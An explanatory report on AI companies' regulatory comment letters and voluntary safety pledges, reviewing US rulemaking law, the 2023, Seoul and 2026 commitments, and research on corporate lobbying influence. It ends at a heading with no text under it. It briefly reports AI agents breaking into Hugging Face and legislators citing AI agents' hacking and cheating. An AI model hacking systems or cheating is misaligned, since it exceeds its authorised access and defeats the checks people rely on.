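# Comparing AI companies' regulatory comment letters with their public safety commitments

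## What do AI companies file with regulators, and what have they publicly promised?

A comment letter is a written submission to a public body about a rule or policy it is considering. Companies in every regulated industry write them, and so do artificial intelligence (AI) developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. These companies have also made pledges, which are voluntary public safety commitments made alone or with others. Most of the pledges concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

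Companies' comment letters and public pledges both address evaluations, disclosure and liability. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Disclosure means giving the public or a government information about models, tests, incidents or safety procedures. Liability is legal responsibility to pay for harm that one's product or conduct causes. On any of these, a company may have told the public what it will do and told a government what it thinks of a rule on the same matter. A company writes its own pledge or agrees on the wording with other companies and a government. In a comment letter, it answers a question that officials framed, and in the United States that answer can end up before a judge.

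### How a comment letter comes about

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US agency must normally publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, before making a binding rule. The notice must give the legal authority for the rule and either its terms or a description of the issues. The agency also opens a docket, a numbered public file, usually online, and sets a deadline for comments. The Act sets no minimum comment period. A 1993 executive order suggests 60 days in most cases, but agencies often allow less.

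Regulators have made few such proposals about frontier AI. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed that developers report to it every quarter if they were training or planning to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its follow-up questions would have covered security measures and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The bureau gave the public 30 days to comment. It had issued no final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

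Once the deadline passes, the agency must consider the comments it received and publish, with the final rule, what the Act calls a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. Courts require much more than that phrase suggests. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court said that an agency must consider and respond to significant comments. A federal appeals court had explained in *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977) that a comment is significant if it raises a relevant point that would, if the agency accepted it, require a change in the rule. An agency may therefore answer ten thousand identical postcards with one short reply, but it must give a reasoned response to a single letter with data that undercut its cost estimate, even if it disagrees with the letter.

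Comment letters also matter if a company later challenges the final rule in court. The company can ask a judge to set the rule aside as "arbitrary and capricious", and the judge generally looks only at the record the agency had when it decided, which includes the comment letters. In 2024, in *Ohio v. EPA*, the Supreme Court paused a federal plan on ozone pollution because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer commenters' concern about whether the plan still made sense if some states dropped out. Courts often refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised with the agency in time.

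This gives lawyers a reason to fill a comment letter with every objection that might be useful later. The letter is therefore good evidence of what the company asked for, but weaker evidence of how much it cares about each item. Counting objections tends to make the company look more hostile than it is.

### Other filings, and what they oblige a government to do

Much of what AI companies have filed in Washington responds to a request for information (RFI), a government call for views that is not tied to a proposed rule, whatever title the agency gives it. Early in 2025, the White House science office used one to gather ideas for a national AI plan and received more than 10,000 responses. An agency that issues an RFI does not have to reply to anyone, and the RFI does not lead directly to a final rule that a court could check against the responses. Because there is no draft text to correct,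 companies describe the policy they would like and choose which subjects to leave out.

European and British consultations fall somewhere between an RFI and a rulemaking. The Treaty on European Union obliges the European Commission to consult interested parties broadly, and the Commission's internal guidelines call for a published summary of the results, but respondents have no right to an individual answer. When the British government has a duty to consult, courts require it to do so while its proposals are still at a formative stage, to give enough reasons and time for an intelligent response, and to consider the responses conscientiously. Government guidance says departments should also publish their response within twelve weeks or explain the delay. A minister who ignores all this risks judicial review. However, the British duty concerns the fairness of the consultation, and it demands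 much less on individual points than the American duty does.

Legislators and governors don't have to do anything in response to a company's letter. These letters often aren't filed in a docket, so they become public only if someone releases them. They can be more specific than comment letters because they can address individual clauses of a bill. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier model safety, and Anthropic wrote to the governor, who later vetoed the bill.

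For oral testimony, a committee invites or summons a witness, members choose the questions, and a knowingly false answer can be a crime. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he favoured a licensing agency for the most capable models. Spoken answers are a poor guide to settled company policy. The prepared statement and the written replies that a committee requests afterwards are better guides, and they also count as filed positions, meaning what a company asks for or opposes in a document addressed to a government body or legislature.

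| Type of document | What prompts it | What the government must do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Comment letter in a notice-and-comment rulemaking | A proposed US rule | Consider it, respond to significant points, and defend the final rule in court on the record |
| Response to an RFI | A US agency's general call for views | Normally nothing |
| Response to a European Commission consultation | A planned EU law, guideline or policy | Consult broadly and, under internal guidelines, publish a summary; no individual replies |
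| Response to a British consultation | A government proposal | Take responses conscientiously into account where a duty to consult exists; guidance asks for a published response |
| Letter to a legislator or governor | Usually a bill | Nothing |
| Testimony | A committee's invitation or summons | Nothing, though committees usually publish a record |

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The Biden White House released the first joint pledge on 21 July 2023. Its *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024, but xAI never signed.

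The companies made eight commitments. They promised to have new models red-teamed, internally and externally, for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also promised to publish a report with every significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, its limitations and its effects on matters such as fairness and bias, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. The promises applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, and the companies meant to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The promises still stand under those terms, though the companies have kept them unevenly.

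Ten months later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed initially, and four more joined later. The list is more international than the American one, with Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. xAI also signed, and Nvidia was among the companies that joined later.

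In the Seoul text, each company undertook to assess a frontier model's risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. Each would set in advance a threshold for intolerable severe risk and, in the extreme case, would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold. The commitment on outside evaluation is weaker. Companies should consider the results of tests by independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate". They also promised to disclose publicly how they carry out these commitments, except where publication would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Each company decides for itself when that exception applies.

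They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Anthropic had already published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Around the February deadline, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs, and xAI published a draft.

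These frameworks work in the same basic way. The company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It tests whether its models are near that threshold and states which safeguards must be in place before it deploys a model that crosses it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for instance, has two thresholds. A model at "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at "Critical" could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

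Frameworks are the most detailed pledges and the easiest to change. Each company writes and interprets its own framework and may revise it. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly. Comparing a framework with a filing therefore requires the version in force on the day of the filing.

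### The White House pact of September 2026

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the newest joint pledge, a short text, at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the executives were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon signed both earlier joint pledges but not this one.

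Coverage of the pact uses two names. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the signed document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) uses the same name. Mascellino, Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, the newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, call it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

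These are almost certainly two names for one document. TechSpot uses the first name for a Truth Social post by Trump, Basu and Hiscott and Hendrycks use the second when linking to the same post, and the signatories and terms match. Most likely, "Accord" is the name of the pact and "Joint Commitment" is the heading of its text. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all artificial intelligence, so the term does not imply that the pact covers only machines smarter than people. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of the same day that replaces the term "artificial intelligence".

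The companies agreed to four layers of control, according to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal. First, each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that its models do not hack into systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" checks them too. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board of directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems they uncover. TechSpot reports that Trump also spoke of a board that would oversee the safety of AI tools, but did not say who would sit on it. The text provides only for a committee of each company's directors.

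The third layer is a new commitment to third-party audits, in which an outside body checks a model or whether a company follows its own safety procedures. In 2023 the companies promised outside red-teaming of models, and at Seoul they promised to consider outside results. Paraphrases of the new pact differ on how binding it is. The Free Press Journal writes that the document "mandates" the layers, while Mascellino writes that companies "should" establish them, which fits a voluntary text better. The companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings, as TechSpot points out. The pact therefore promises less public disclosure than the 2023 commitments did.

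Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it included no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

| Pledge | Who signed | Evaluations | Disclosure | Liability | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first, sixteen by 2024; not xAI | Internal and external red-teaming of new, more powerful models | Public report with each significant new model; sharing of risk information with governments and other companies | Nothing | Voluntary, until similar regulation takes effect |
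| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies at first, later twenty, from several continents | Risk assessment against thresholds the company sets; outside results "as appropriate" | Public transparency, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets; a published framework | Nothing | Voluntary |
| Companies' own safety frameworks, from September 2023 | Each company alone | Tests for named dangerous capabilities | Varies; often a summary of results at release | Rules for preventing harm, none for paying for it | Voluntary at first, and open to revision; California law now requires large developers to publish and follow one |
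| White House Accord, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Internal monitoring, an internal check and an outside audit of controls | Reports to a board committee; no duty to publish | Nothing | "Morally binding"; no enforcement mechanism |

This list is incomplete. In August 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others had met officials at the White House and come away with another voluntary framework. Its text is secret, so nobody can compare it with the companies' filings.

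### What the companies left out

No company promised in any of the joint texts to pay for harm, accept a particular standard of fault, carry insurance or refrain from contesting claims. Some of the wording does sound close to liability. The Seoul signatories wrote of being accountable, but they meant internal governance, with assigned roles and enough resources. The signatories of the 2026 text declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which covers who should do the work but not who bears the loss when the work fails. OpenAI's framework puts a dollar figure on severe harm but does not address who would owe the money.

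The companies have thought about liability. Anthropic's stock market prospectus warned investors that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reports, and OpenAI was already facing a class action over an incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Lawyers have an obvious reason to keep liability out of voluntary commitments, since a plaintiff could quote them. Whatever the motive, the omission means that a company that files against a liability rule contradicts no specific promise.

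The joint texts also have narrower gaps. None of them gives outsiders a right to see a full evaluation or sets a consequence for missing a commitment.

### A promise to act and support for a law

Suppose a company publishes its safety test results with every new model, as it promised in 2023, and then files a letter opposing a rule that would make publication compulsory. The company has not broken its promise, because it promised to publish the results, not to support a legal requirement to do so.

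A company can follow a safety practice voluntarily and still object to a law that requires it. The company can drop a voluntary practice when its circumstances change, but only the government can repeal a legal duty. Under a law, an official or a judge decides whether the company has complied, and failure brings a penalty. Legislators also have to set definitions and deadlines, and they may set them badly. Opposing a law therefore does not prove that a company's pledge was insincere. Supporting one does not prove public spirit either, because a law also covers rivals, and a company that already pays for testing may want its competitors to pay for it too.

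California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to a million dollars for a violation. The developer still writes most of the framework, but a document that was only a pledge in 2025 could now expose the company to a suit by the state's attorney general, even if the company's conduct hasn't changed. Other states have passed frontier AI safety laws too. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three states' laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) and called recent hacking and cheating by AI agents "a warning shot to us all".

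The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fits neither category neatly. It is voluntary, but a company that signs it can show that it complies with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, by following the code. The European Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would get by proving compliance in other ways. A company that declines to sign must still meet the Act's requirements, so its refusal is a choice about how to comply and should not be read as a rejection of those requirements.

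Even a plain pledge can have legal effect. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise to consumers as a deceptive practice, as it did with Facebook's privacy promises, which led to a settlement in 2011. Investors can also sue over misleading statements. But courts tend to dismiss vague aspirations as sales talk, so precise pledges carry more legal risk, and a cautious general counsel will prefer vague ones. Enforcement also depends on political will. Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors in AI.

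The joint pledges mention legislation but don't commit anyone to supporting it. The 2023 signatories expected regulation to replace their promises one day. The 2026 signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into laws or regulations, and promised to carry them out regardless, Mascellino writes. Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start", according to Basu, and Zuckerberg used the same words. Each signatory remains free to oppose any bill that would write the four layers into law.

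## Do corporate comment letters change the rules?

A comment letter is a clue to what a company wants. If agencies also act on these letters, a company can use one to weaken a duty that it has publicly promised to honour, so the letter deserves as much scrutiny as the promise. For decades, political scientists have studied whether agencies do this, mostly by comparing proposed rules with final ones. Final rules often move in the direction that companies asked for, but it is much harder to establish how much of that movement the letters caused.

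### Business comments on ordinary rules

The best-known study, *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006), analysed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters had an important influence on the content of final rules and that other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as the business share of commenters rose.

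This kind of research relies on people to read and score documents. Susan Webb Yackee (2019), in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, describes how this was done in a closely related study of 40 rules from four agencies. Coders read each comment alongside the proposed and final versions of the rule, then recorded how the rule had changed overall and whether the agency had adopted the main changes that commenters requested. If an agency proposed monthly safety reports but settled on yearly ones, for example, a coder would record a shift towards less regulation, and a trade association that had asked for less would count as having got what it wanted. In that study, the direction in which rules changed closely matched the direction commenters wanted.

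Scores like these measure the direction of a change better than its importance. The rules also date from before most agencies took comments online. And business may win for legitimate reasons, since companies often know more about a rule's costs and technical details than other commenters. Yackee distinguishes influence from capture, in which an industry controls its regulator. Her later work on 36 transport rules found that business influenced some of them but did not dominate.

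Companies also often comment unopposed. *Representative Rulemaking* (Rossi and Stack, 2023) describes a study by Marissa Golden of eight environmental and road-safety rules, five of which drew no comments from citizens' groups or individuals. If an agency hears from only one side, any change it makes will tend to favour that side. Other groups can succeed when they organise. Maraam Dwidar, in research discussed in a Niskanen Center interview, found that agencies change rules after comments, especially those from coalitions of very different organisations. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006), which examined 40 rules and 1,444 comments, found that attention from Congress reduced interest groups' influence, while attention from the president did not.

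### What agencies concede on high-stakes rules

Any binding rule on frontier AI would attract far more attention than a typical transport rule. In *When Will They Listen?*, a study for the Mercatus Center, Stuart Shapiro examined 12 rules from seven agencies, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million. He divided the comments into 708 separate issues and found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of them.

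How often agencies agreed depended heavily on the kind of request. They agreed to 54 percent of requests for clearer wording and 38 percent of requests for substantive changes. They accepted 29 percent of economic arguments and 14 percent of legal ones, although they gave legal objections the longest replies. This pattern would make sense if both commenters and agencies were writing for a judge who might later review the rule.

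Shapiro found less of a tilt towards industry than the Yackees did. Agencies turned down 65 percent of requests for stricter rules and 59 percent of requests for looser ones, which he treats as no real difference. It also didn't help if several commenters raised the same issue. But he counted issues rather than commenters, so his figures don't test whether an agency treats the same request differently when a company makes it.

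The gap between 54 and 38 percent is a reason for caution when judging AI companies' letters by their success rate. A company that wins ten clarifications but loses on the main obligation has changed little despite its high success rate.

### Companies' letters to the securities regulator

*Comments that Count* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the success of individual comment letters on 25 corporate governance rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, proposed and finalised between 2007 and 2023. Excluding more than 400,000 form letters left 6,621 distinct letters, 327 of them from listed companies other than investment firms.

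GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, sorted the letters into pro-management, pro-shareholder and neutral. It classified 96 percent of the companies' letters as pro-management, compared with 29 percent of academics' letters and 23 percent of institutional investors'. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, because a letter counts as pro-management if it favours lower compliance costs, which shareholders may also want.

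The more original step was to track citations. When the SEC issues a final rule, it explains each change and cites letters for and against it, usually in footnotes. Using GPT-4 and manual checks, the researchers identified 49 material changes, such as a dropped provision or a new threshold. They judged that 28 favoured management, 13 favoured shareholders and 8 favoured neither. A letter gained a point each time the SEC cited it in discussing a change that favoured its author, and lost a point when the change went against the author.

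One of the rules concerned executives who set up plans to trade their own company's shares. The SEC proposed making them wait 120 days before the first trade. Chevron, FedEx and others wrote that this was too long, while the union federation AFL-CIO and the Council of Institutional Investors supported a longer wait. The final rule cut the minimum to 90 days, with 120 as the maximum, so Chevron's letter gained a point and the AFL-CIO's lost one.

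On this measure, companies' letters scored 0.354 net changes higher than academics' letters, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, after adjustment for the rule and for the letter's length and quality. The SEC also cited companies' letters about 69 percent more often than academics'. It cited institutional investors' letters more often than academics' too, but those letters scored no higher on net changes.

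GPT-4 also rated how sophisticated each letter was. More sophisticated letters generally did better, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for who had written them. The researchers suspect that the SEC listens more closely to those who can afford to sue. It has reason to, because federal courts threw out SEC rules in 2011, 2023 and 2024. Companies also did better when their letters resembled those of trade associations and law firms.

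Only about one listed company in 300 sent a letter on any given rule. Companies were more likely to write if they were large, had a chief executive who also chaired the board, had fewer shares held by institutions, or had low profits. Researchers often treat the last three traits as signs of weak oversight of managers.

The scoring is itself biased, because the SEC moved towards management about twice as often as towards shareholders. A group that nearly always sides with management, and whose letters the SEC cites, will score higher even if its letters persuaded nobody.

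Du and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection, which they call "regulatory theater," that the SEC might propose harsh rules and soften them later whatever anyone writes. They use share prices to argue against it. Over the three days around a final rule, companies with a pro-management letter that the SEC had cited for a pro-management change lost 0.72 percent relative to the market, while the other companies that had commented gained 0.68 percent. If investors had expected the SEC to soften the rule anyway, the researchers argue, prices would not have moved. They think the first group's shares did worse because investors saw that its managers had weakened a rule to protect themselves.

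The price movements are good evidence that the final rules surprised investors, but weaker evidence that the letters changed the rules, because officials may have already planned changes that investors failed to predict. Du and colleagues don't claim that the letters alone caused the changes. They treat a letter as the visible part of a wider effort that may include private meetings. The share-price result may not transfer to AI safety rules, which mostly involve conflicts between a company and outsiders rather than between managers and shareholders. The citation method would work for any AI rule for which an agency publishes detailed reasons.

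### Why a match does not prove influence

Suppose an agency proposes that AI developers report safety incidents within three days. A company writes that three days is too short, and the final rule allows fifteen. The company has succeeded, but to say that its letter influenced the rule, a researcher would have to know what the agency would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

The agency may have meant to allow fifteen days all along and proposed three so that it could appear responsive later. Shapiro raised this possibility in earlier work and offers it as one explanation for his results. Another explanation is that agencies look for concessions that leave a rule's central provisions unchanged.

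The company may also have commented because it expected to succeed. Devin Judge-Lord encountered this problem in *Do Public Pressure Campaigns Influence Bureaucratic Policymaking?* when testing whether mass letter-writing helps the coalitions that organise it. Groups may mobilise where they already expect success, in which case a high success rate partly reflects good forecasting. But the forecasts can't be perfect. If companies knew officials' preferences exactly and commented only to obtain changes, every rule that drew comments would change, and Judge-Lord's formal model starts from the fact that some don't. Companies may also comment because they fear a rule that an agency is determined to issue, in which case their success rate would understate their influence.

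The company's letter may not have been the only pressure on the agency to choose fifteen days. *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober 2020) reports that regulated companies use both private meetings and public comments more than other groups do, so the same company may also have made its case in person. Members of Congress may have called the agency. Some of the nonprofits that wrote in support may have received grants from the company, a pattern *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues 2021) investigated. The White House may also have intervened, because its regulatory office reviews most agencies' significant rules before they become final. Yackee reports that when groups lobbied that office about a rule, the rule's text changed by 18 percent on average during this final review.

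Comparing texts can miss influence as well as exaggerate it. If the company had persuaded the agency to write fifteen days into the original proposal, it would have had no change to request. The proposed and final rules would match, and a coder would record no influence.

Because these errors run in opposite directions, the share of requests that an agency grants could overstate or understate the letters' influence. Random assignment would solve much of the problem, but researchers can't choose which companies write to a regulator. According to Yackee's review, firm causal claims are scarce mainly because studies rely on observational data.

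### Lobbying before there is a proposal

Rossi and Stack list several strong reasons for agencies to settle the main questions before they publish a proposed rule. Writing a proposal takes a great deal of staff time, and people grow attached to what they have drafted. Courts also require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposed one, so an agency that changes too much may have to start again. And officials generally don't have to record whom they talk to before the proposal appears.

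A few agencies kept records anyway. Rossi and Stack recount a study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of 90 standards for hazardous air pollutants. The Environmental Protection Agency had logged an average of 178 outside contacts per standard before the proposal, more than double the number of comments it received afterwards. Industry averaged 84 meetings, calls and letters per standard, compared with 0.7 for public interest groups. Kimberly Krawiec found a similar imbalance in the logs for the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading on their own account. Financial firms, their trade groups and major law firms accounted for 93 percent of the contacts in meetings before the proposal.

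*The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee, 2012) tried to measure the effect of lobbying agencies off the public record, which is what "ex parte" means here. Yackee studied 19 rules from seven transport agencies. Each rule began with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency describes how it might regulate and asks for comments before it drafts a proposal. Her team drew a sample of 230 people and organisations that had commented at this stage and interviewed 133 of them by telephone. Of the 126 who answered the question about private contact, 49 had talked to officials outside their written comment.

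Coders then compared each advance notice with the proposal or withdrawal that followed. They scored whether the agency had moved towards more regulation, less regulation or neither, and scored what each commenter wanted in the same way. The estimated chance that the agency moved in a commenter's preferred direction was 82 percent for commenters with private contact and 58 percent for those without. The difference remained when Yackee accounted for other tactics, such as working through Congress or the courts.

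Private contact also seemed to help people stop rules altogether. Among rules that agencies later withdrew, it was associated with a 41-percentage-point higher chance of getting the desired outcome, compared with 18 points among rules that agencies finished. The first figure is based on 41 respondents and seven rules, and Yackee calls both results suggestive.

In her data, state and federal bodies made up 39 percent of those with private contact, businesses 31 percent, and unions, citizens and other groups 31 percent. Government bodies gave their own contacts the highest ratings for influence, and businesses gave theirs the lowest. These findings do not fit a simple account of business control, but the percentages count a company that called twenty times only once.

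The 24-point gap doesn't prove persuasion either, because it would also appear if officials preferred to talk to people who already agreed with them. Yackee also found her respondents through their written comments, so she missed anyone who lobbied only in private. She argues that few people do this, because a written comment protects the right to sue later.

An older study by Wesley Magat and colleagues, which Rossi and Stack summarise, compared industry's comments on early drafts of pollution standards with the public comments made after the formal proposals. The early comments substantially weakened the standards, while the later ones had very little effect.

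### What this means for responses to RFIs

Officials are most open to persuasion when they issue a request for information (RFI), so a company's response could have more influence than a comment on a finished proposal, but that influence is also harder to show.

Advance notices are the closest thing to an RFI that researchers have studied in detail, and the results are mixed. Yackee and several co-authors examined 36 transport rules that began with an advance notice and found signs that early written comments shaped the proposals and helped to stop unwanted rules. In her telephone survey, however, commenters who believed their written comment had mattered were not significantly more likely to get the outcome they wanted, once she accounted for private contact. An advance notice at least gives coders a starting point, because the agency says what it is considering, whereas many RFIs contain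 only questions.

The White House's request for comments in early 2025 shows why a letter's influence is hard to trace. Anyone can compare a company's response with the AI Action Plan the administration published that July, but there was no earlier draft to show what the response might have changed. A recommendation that appears in both documents might have come from the company, from another response, or from officials who already held that view. The company might also have written what it knew the administration wanted to hear. Unusual wording that appears first in one response and later in the policy would be better evidence of the letter's influence than a shared theme, though the company could have supplied the same wording in a meeting.

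If no rule follows an RFI, the reason is also unclear. A company may have lobbied against a rule, or the agency may never have planned one.

A response to an RFI is still public, dated evidence of what a company asked for. Researchers can compare that request with the company's pledges without first proving that it worked.

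## What have studies of other industries found when they compared companies' statements?

Comparing what a company tells a government with what it tells everyone else requires two sets of statements on the same subject and a rule for deciding when they differ. Few researchers have made this comparison. Coleman (2017), in *How Cheap Is Corporate Talk?*, compared what oil and ethanol companies told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about a fuel rule with what they told their investors. InfluenceMap, a London think tank, scores companies' lobbying on climate policy using a method explained in its *LobbyMap Methodology*, and has compared those scores with the companies' climate pledges.

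Both studies found wide gaps between companies' statements, mostly in the companies' favor. Neither study showed that any company had lied, and both results depend heavily on what the researchers chose to count.

### Warnings for the regulator, reassurance for investors

Coleman, a law professor, begins with a case from 1970. Lee Iacocca, then president of Ford, warned that the bill that became the Clean Air Act "could prevent continued production of automobiles". In Ford's annual report for the same year, Iacocca and Henry Ford II told shareholders they had "no doubt that our industry will continue to grow". The statements leave opposite impressions but don't strictly contradict each other, because Iacocca may have expected his warnings to soften the law. The EPA did later delay some of the standards he feared. Coleman argues that most companies with two audiences avoid flat contradictions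 and rely on omission, ambiguity and exaggeration, so he set out to measure emphasis.

His test case was the Renewable Fuel Standard, which makes oil companies blend ethanol and other renewable fuels into the fuel they sell. The EPA sets the required amounts each year, so companies comment repeatedly on much the same question. The standard shifts sales from the oil industry to ethanol producers. Officials can't simply ignore the oil industry's warnings, because some turn out to be true. For example, Congress required 500 million gallons of cellulosic biofuel, made from sources such as grass and wood, for 2012, but producers made none.

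For the second audience, Coleman used the annual report that a listed company files with the SEC, the securities regulator, usually on Form 10-K. The report must describe the main risks to the business. Investors can sue over misleading statements in it under SEC Rule 10b-5, so the company has a reason to be careful.

Thirty-six public companies commented on the standard between 2010 and 2013. Sixteen opposed it, mostly oil companies but also Boeing, Caterpillar and Ford. Twenty supported it, including ethanol producers and businesses that benefit indirectly, such as the farm equipment maker Deere. Some wrote in more than one year, for a total of 56 letters. Coleman paired each letter with the first annual report the company filed after the EPA finalised that year's standard. The EPA had never moved far from the volumes it proposed, so a company whose annual report showed little concern could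 not easily claim that it had expected a more lenient rule. The exception to this timing was the 2013 standard, which the EPA did not finish until August, but even then companies could guess the outcome from the agency's record.

A coder identified 739 statements in more than 10,000 pages of letters and annual reports, using 59 codes for different kinds of statement. These included claims that the company could not feasibly comply, claims that its production costs would rise, and warnings about food prices. Coleman based his comparison on the 218 statements that predicted how the standard would affect the company itself, because such predictions appear in both letters and annual reports. Companies would not be expected to request a lower ethanol target in an annual report, so counting those requests would have guaranteed a gap between the two.

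Each kind of harm counted once per document, however often the company mentioned it, so a long letter scored no higher than a short one with the same arguments. The drawback is that a forecast of slightly higher costs counted as much as a claim that compliance was impossible.

On average, the opponents named 2.78 harms to themselves in a letter to the EPA and 0.87 in an annual report to investors. Thirteen of the 16 named more harms in their letters than in their annual reports. Shell's US fuel business told the EPA that, without changes, the standard would "limit the supply of gasoline" and cause "severe economic harm". In its annual report, the parent company said only that such policies were expanding the market for biofuels and that Shell was one of the world's largest biofuel producers.

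Another of Coleman's examples is less convincing. ConocoPhillips told investors that it had met the requirements so far and was preparing for future ones. It also endorsed the comments of a trade association that had called the planned standard infeasible. But the association objected to the start date, which it wanted to move from January 2010 to January 2011, so ConocoPhillips could have been on course to comply and still have wanted another year.

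### Why the study includes ethanol companies

The ethanol companies' statements suggest that comment letters don't naturally draw out more predictions than annual reports do. These companies expected to profit from the standard and, in Coleman's view, had reason to say so to both the EPA and investors. Yet they named 0.21 benefits to themselves per letter, compared with 0.58 per annual report. Nine of the 20 companies named more benefits to investors, nine named the same number to both audiences, and two named more to the EPA.

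This makes it unlikely that format alone explains the oil companies' gap, but the comparison isn't exact because Coleman counted harms for the opponents and benefits for the supporters. Companies may be more inclined to complain about cost than to discuss profit in a letter about a proposed rule, so the format could affect the two groups in opposite directions. The SEC's rules weaken that explanation because they require a company to discuss its most significant risks in its annual report. A serious harm to an oil company belongs there at least as much as in a letter to the EPA.

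The ethanol figures are also very small, at about one benefit for every five letters, so a few more or fewer statements could change the result.

### What the statistics can and cannot settle

Coleman used two tests to see whether chance could explain the gap. A paired t-test subtracts the number of harms each company named to investors from the number it named to the EPA, then averages the differences across companies. It then estimates how often an average that large would occur if there were no real difference. The estimate was about 3 in 1,000 for the opponents and about 1 in 20, a borderline result, for the ethanol companies.

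The other test, Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney, compares the counts by rank, so one company with an extreme count can't produce the result by itself. It gave nearly the same answers. However, it is meant for two unrelated groups, and here the same companies appear in both, so a related test for matched pairs would have suited the data better. The choice probably matters little, because the pattern is visible without either test. If each opponent had been equally likely to lean either way, 13 or more of the 16 would have leaned towards the EPA only about 1 percent of the time.

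Neither test can detect a mistake in the coding, and a single person coded all the documents. A coder will almost always notice whether a page comes from a letter or an annual report. One who expected oil companies to complain to the EPA might read a vague sentence in a letter as a prediction of harm and pass over a similar sentence in an annual report. That would produce the gap Coleman was looking for, and it would be statistically significant in both tests. If several people had coded every document separately, their disagreements would at least have shown which cases were doubtful.

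In Coleman's partial check, two people coded a random sample of 48 passages and agreed 83.8 percent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83, and researchers commonly accept 0.8. The sample contained 74 coded statements, a tenth of the total, all from 2013. Random errors at that rate could not plausibly turn equal counts into a threefold gap, but a bias shared by both coders could still inflate the gap without lowering their agreement.

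A smaller problem is how Coleman sorted the companies. Coleman classified companies as opponents partly by counting the harms and benefits each one predicted, then analysed the same counts. The label clearly fits ExxonMobil and Chevron, but classifying borderline companies this way could exaggerate the gap.

### Different stories, or different jobs?

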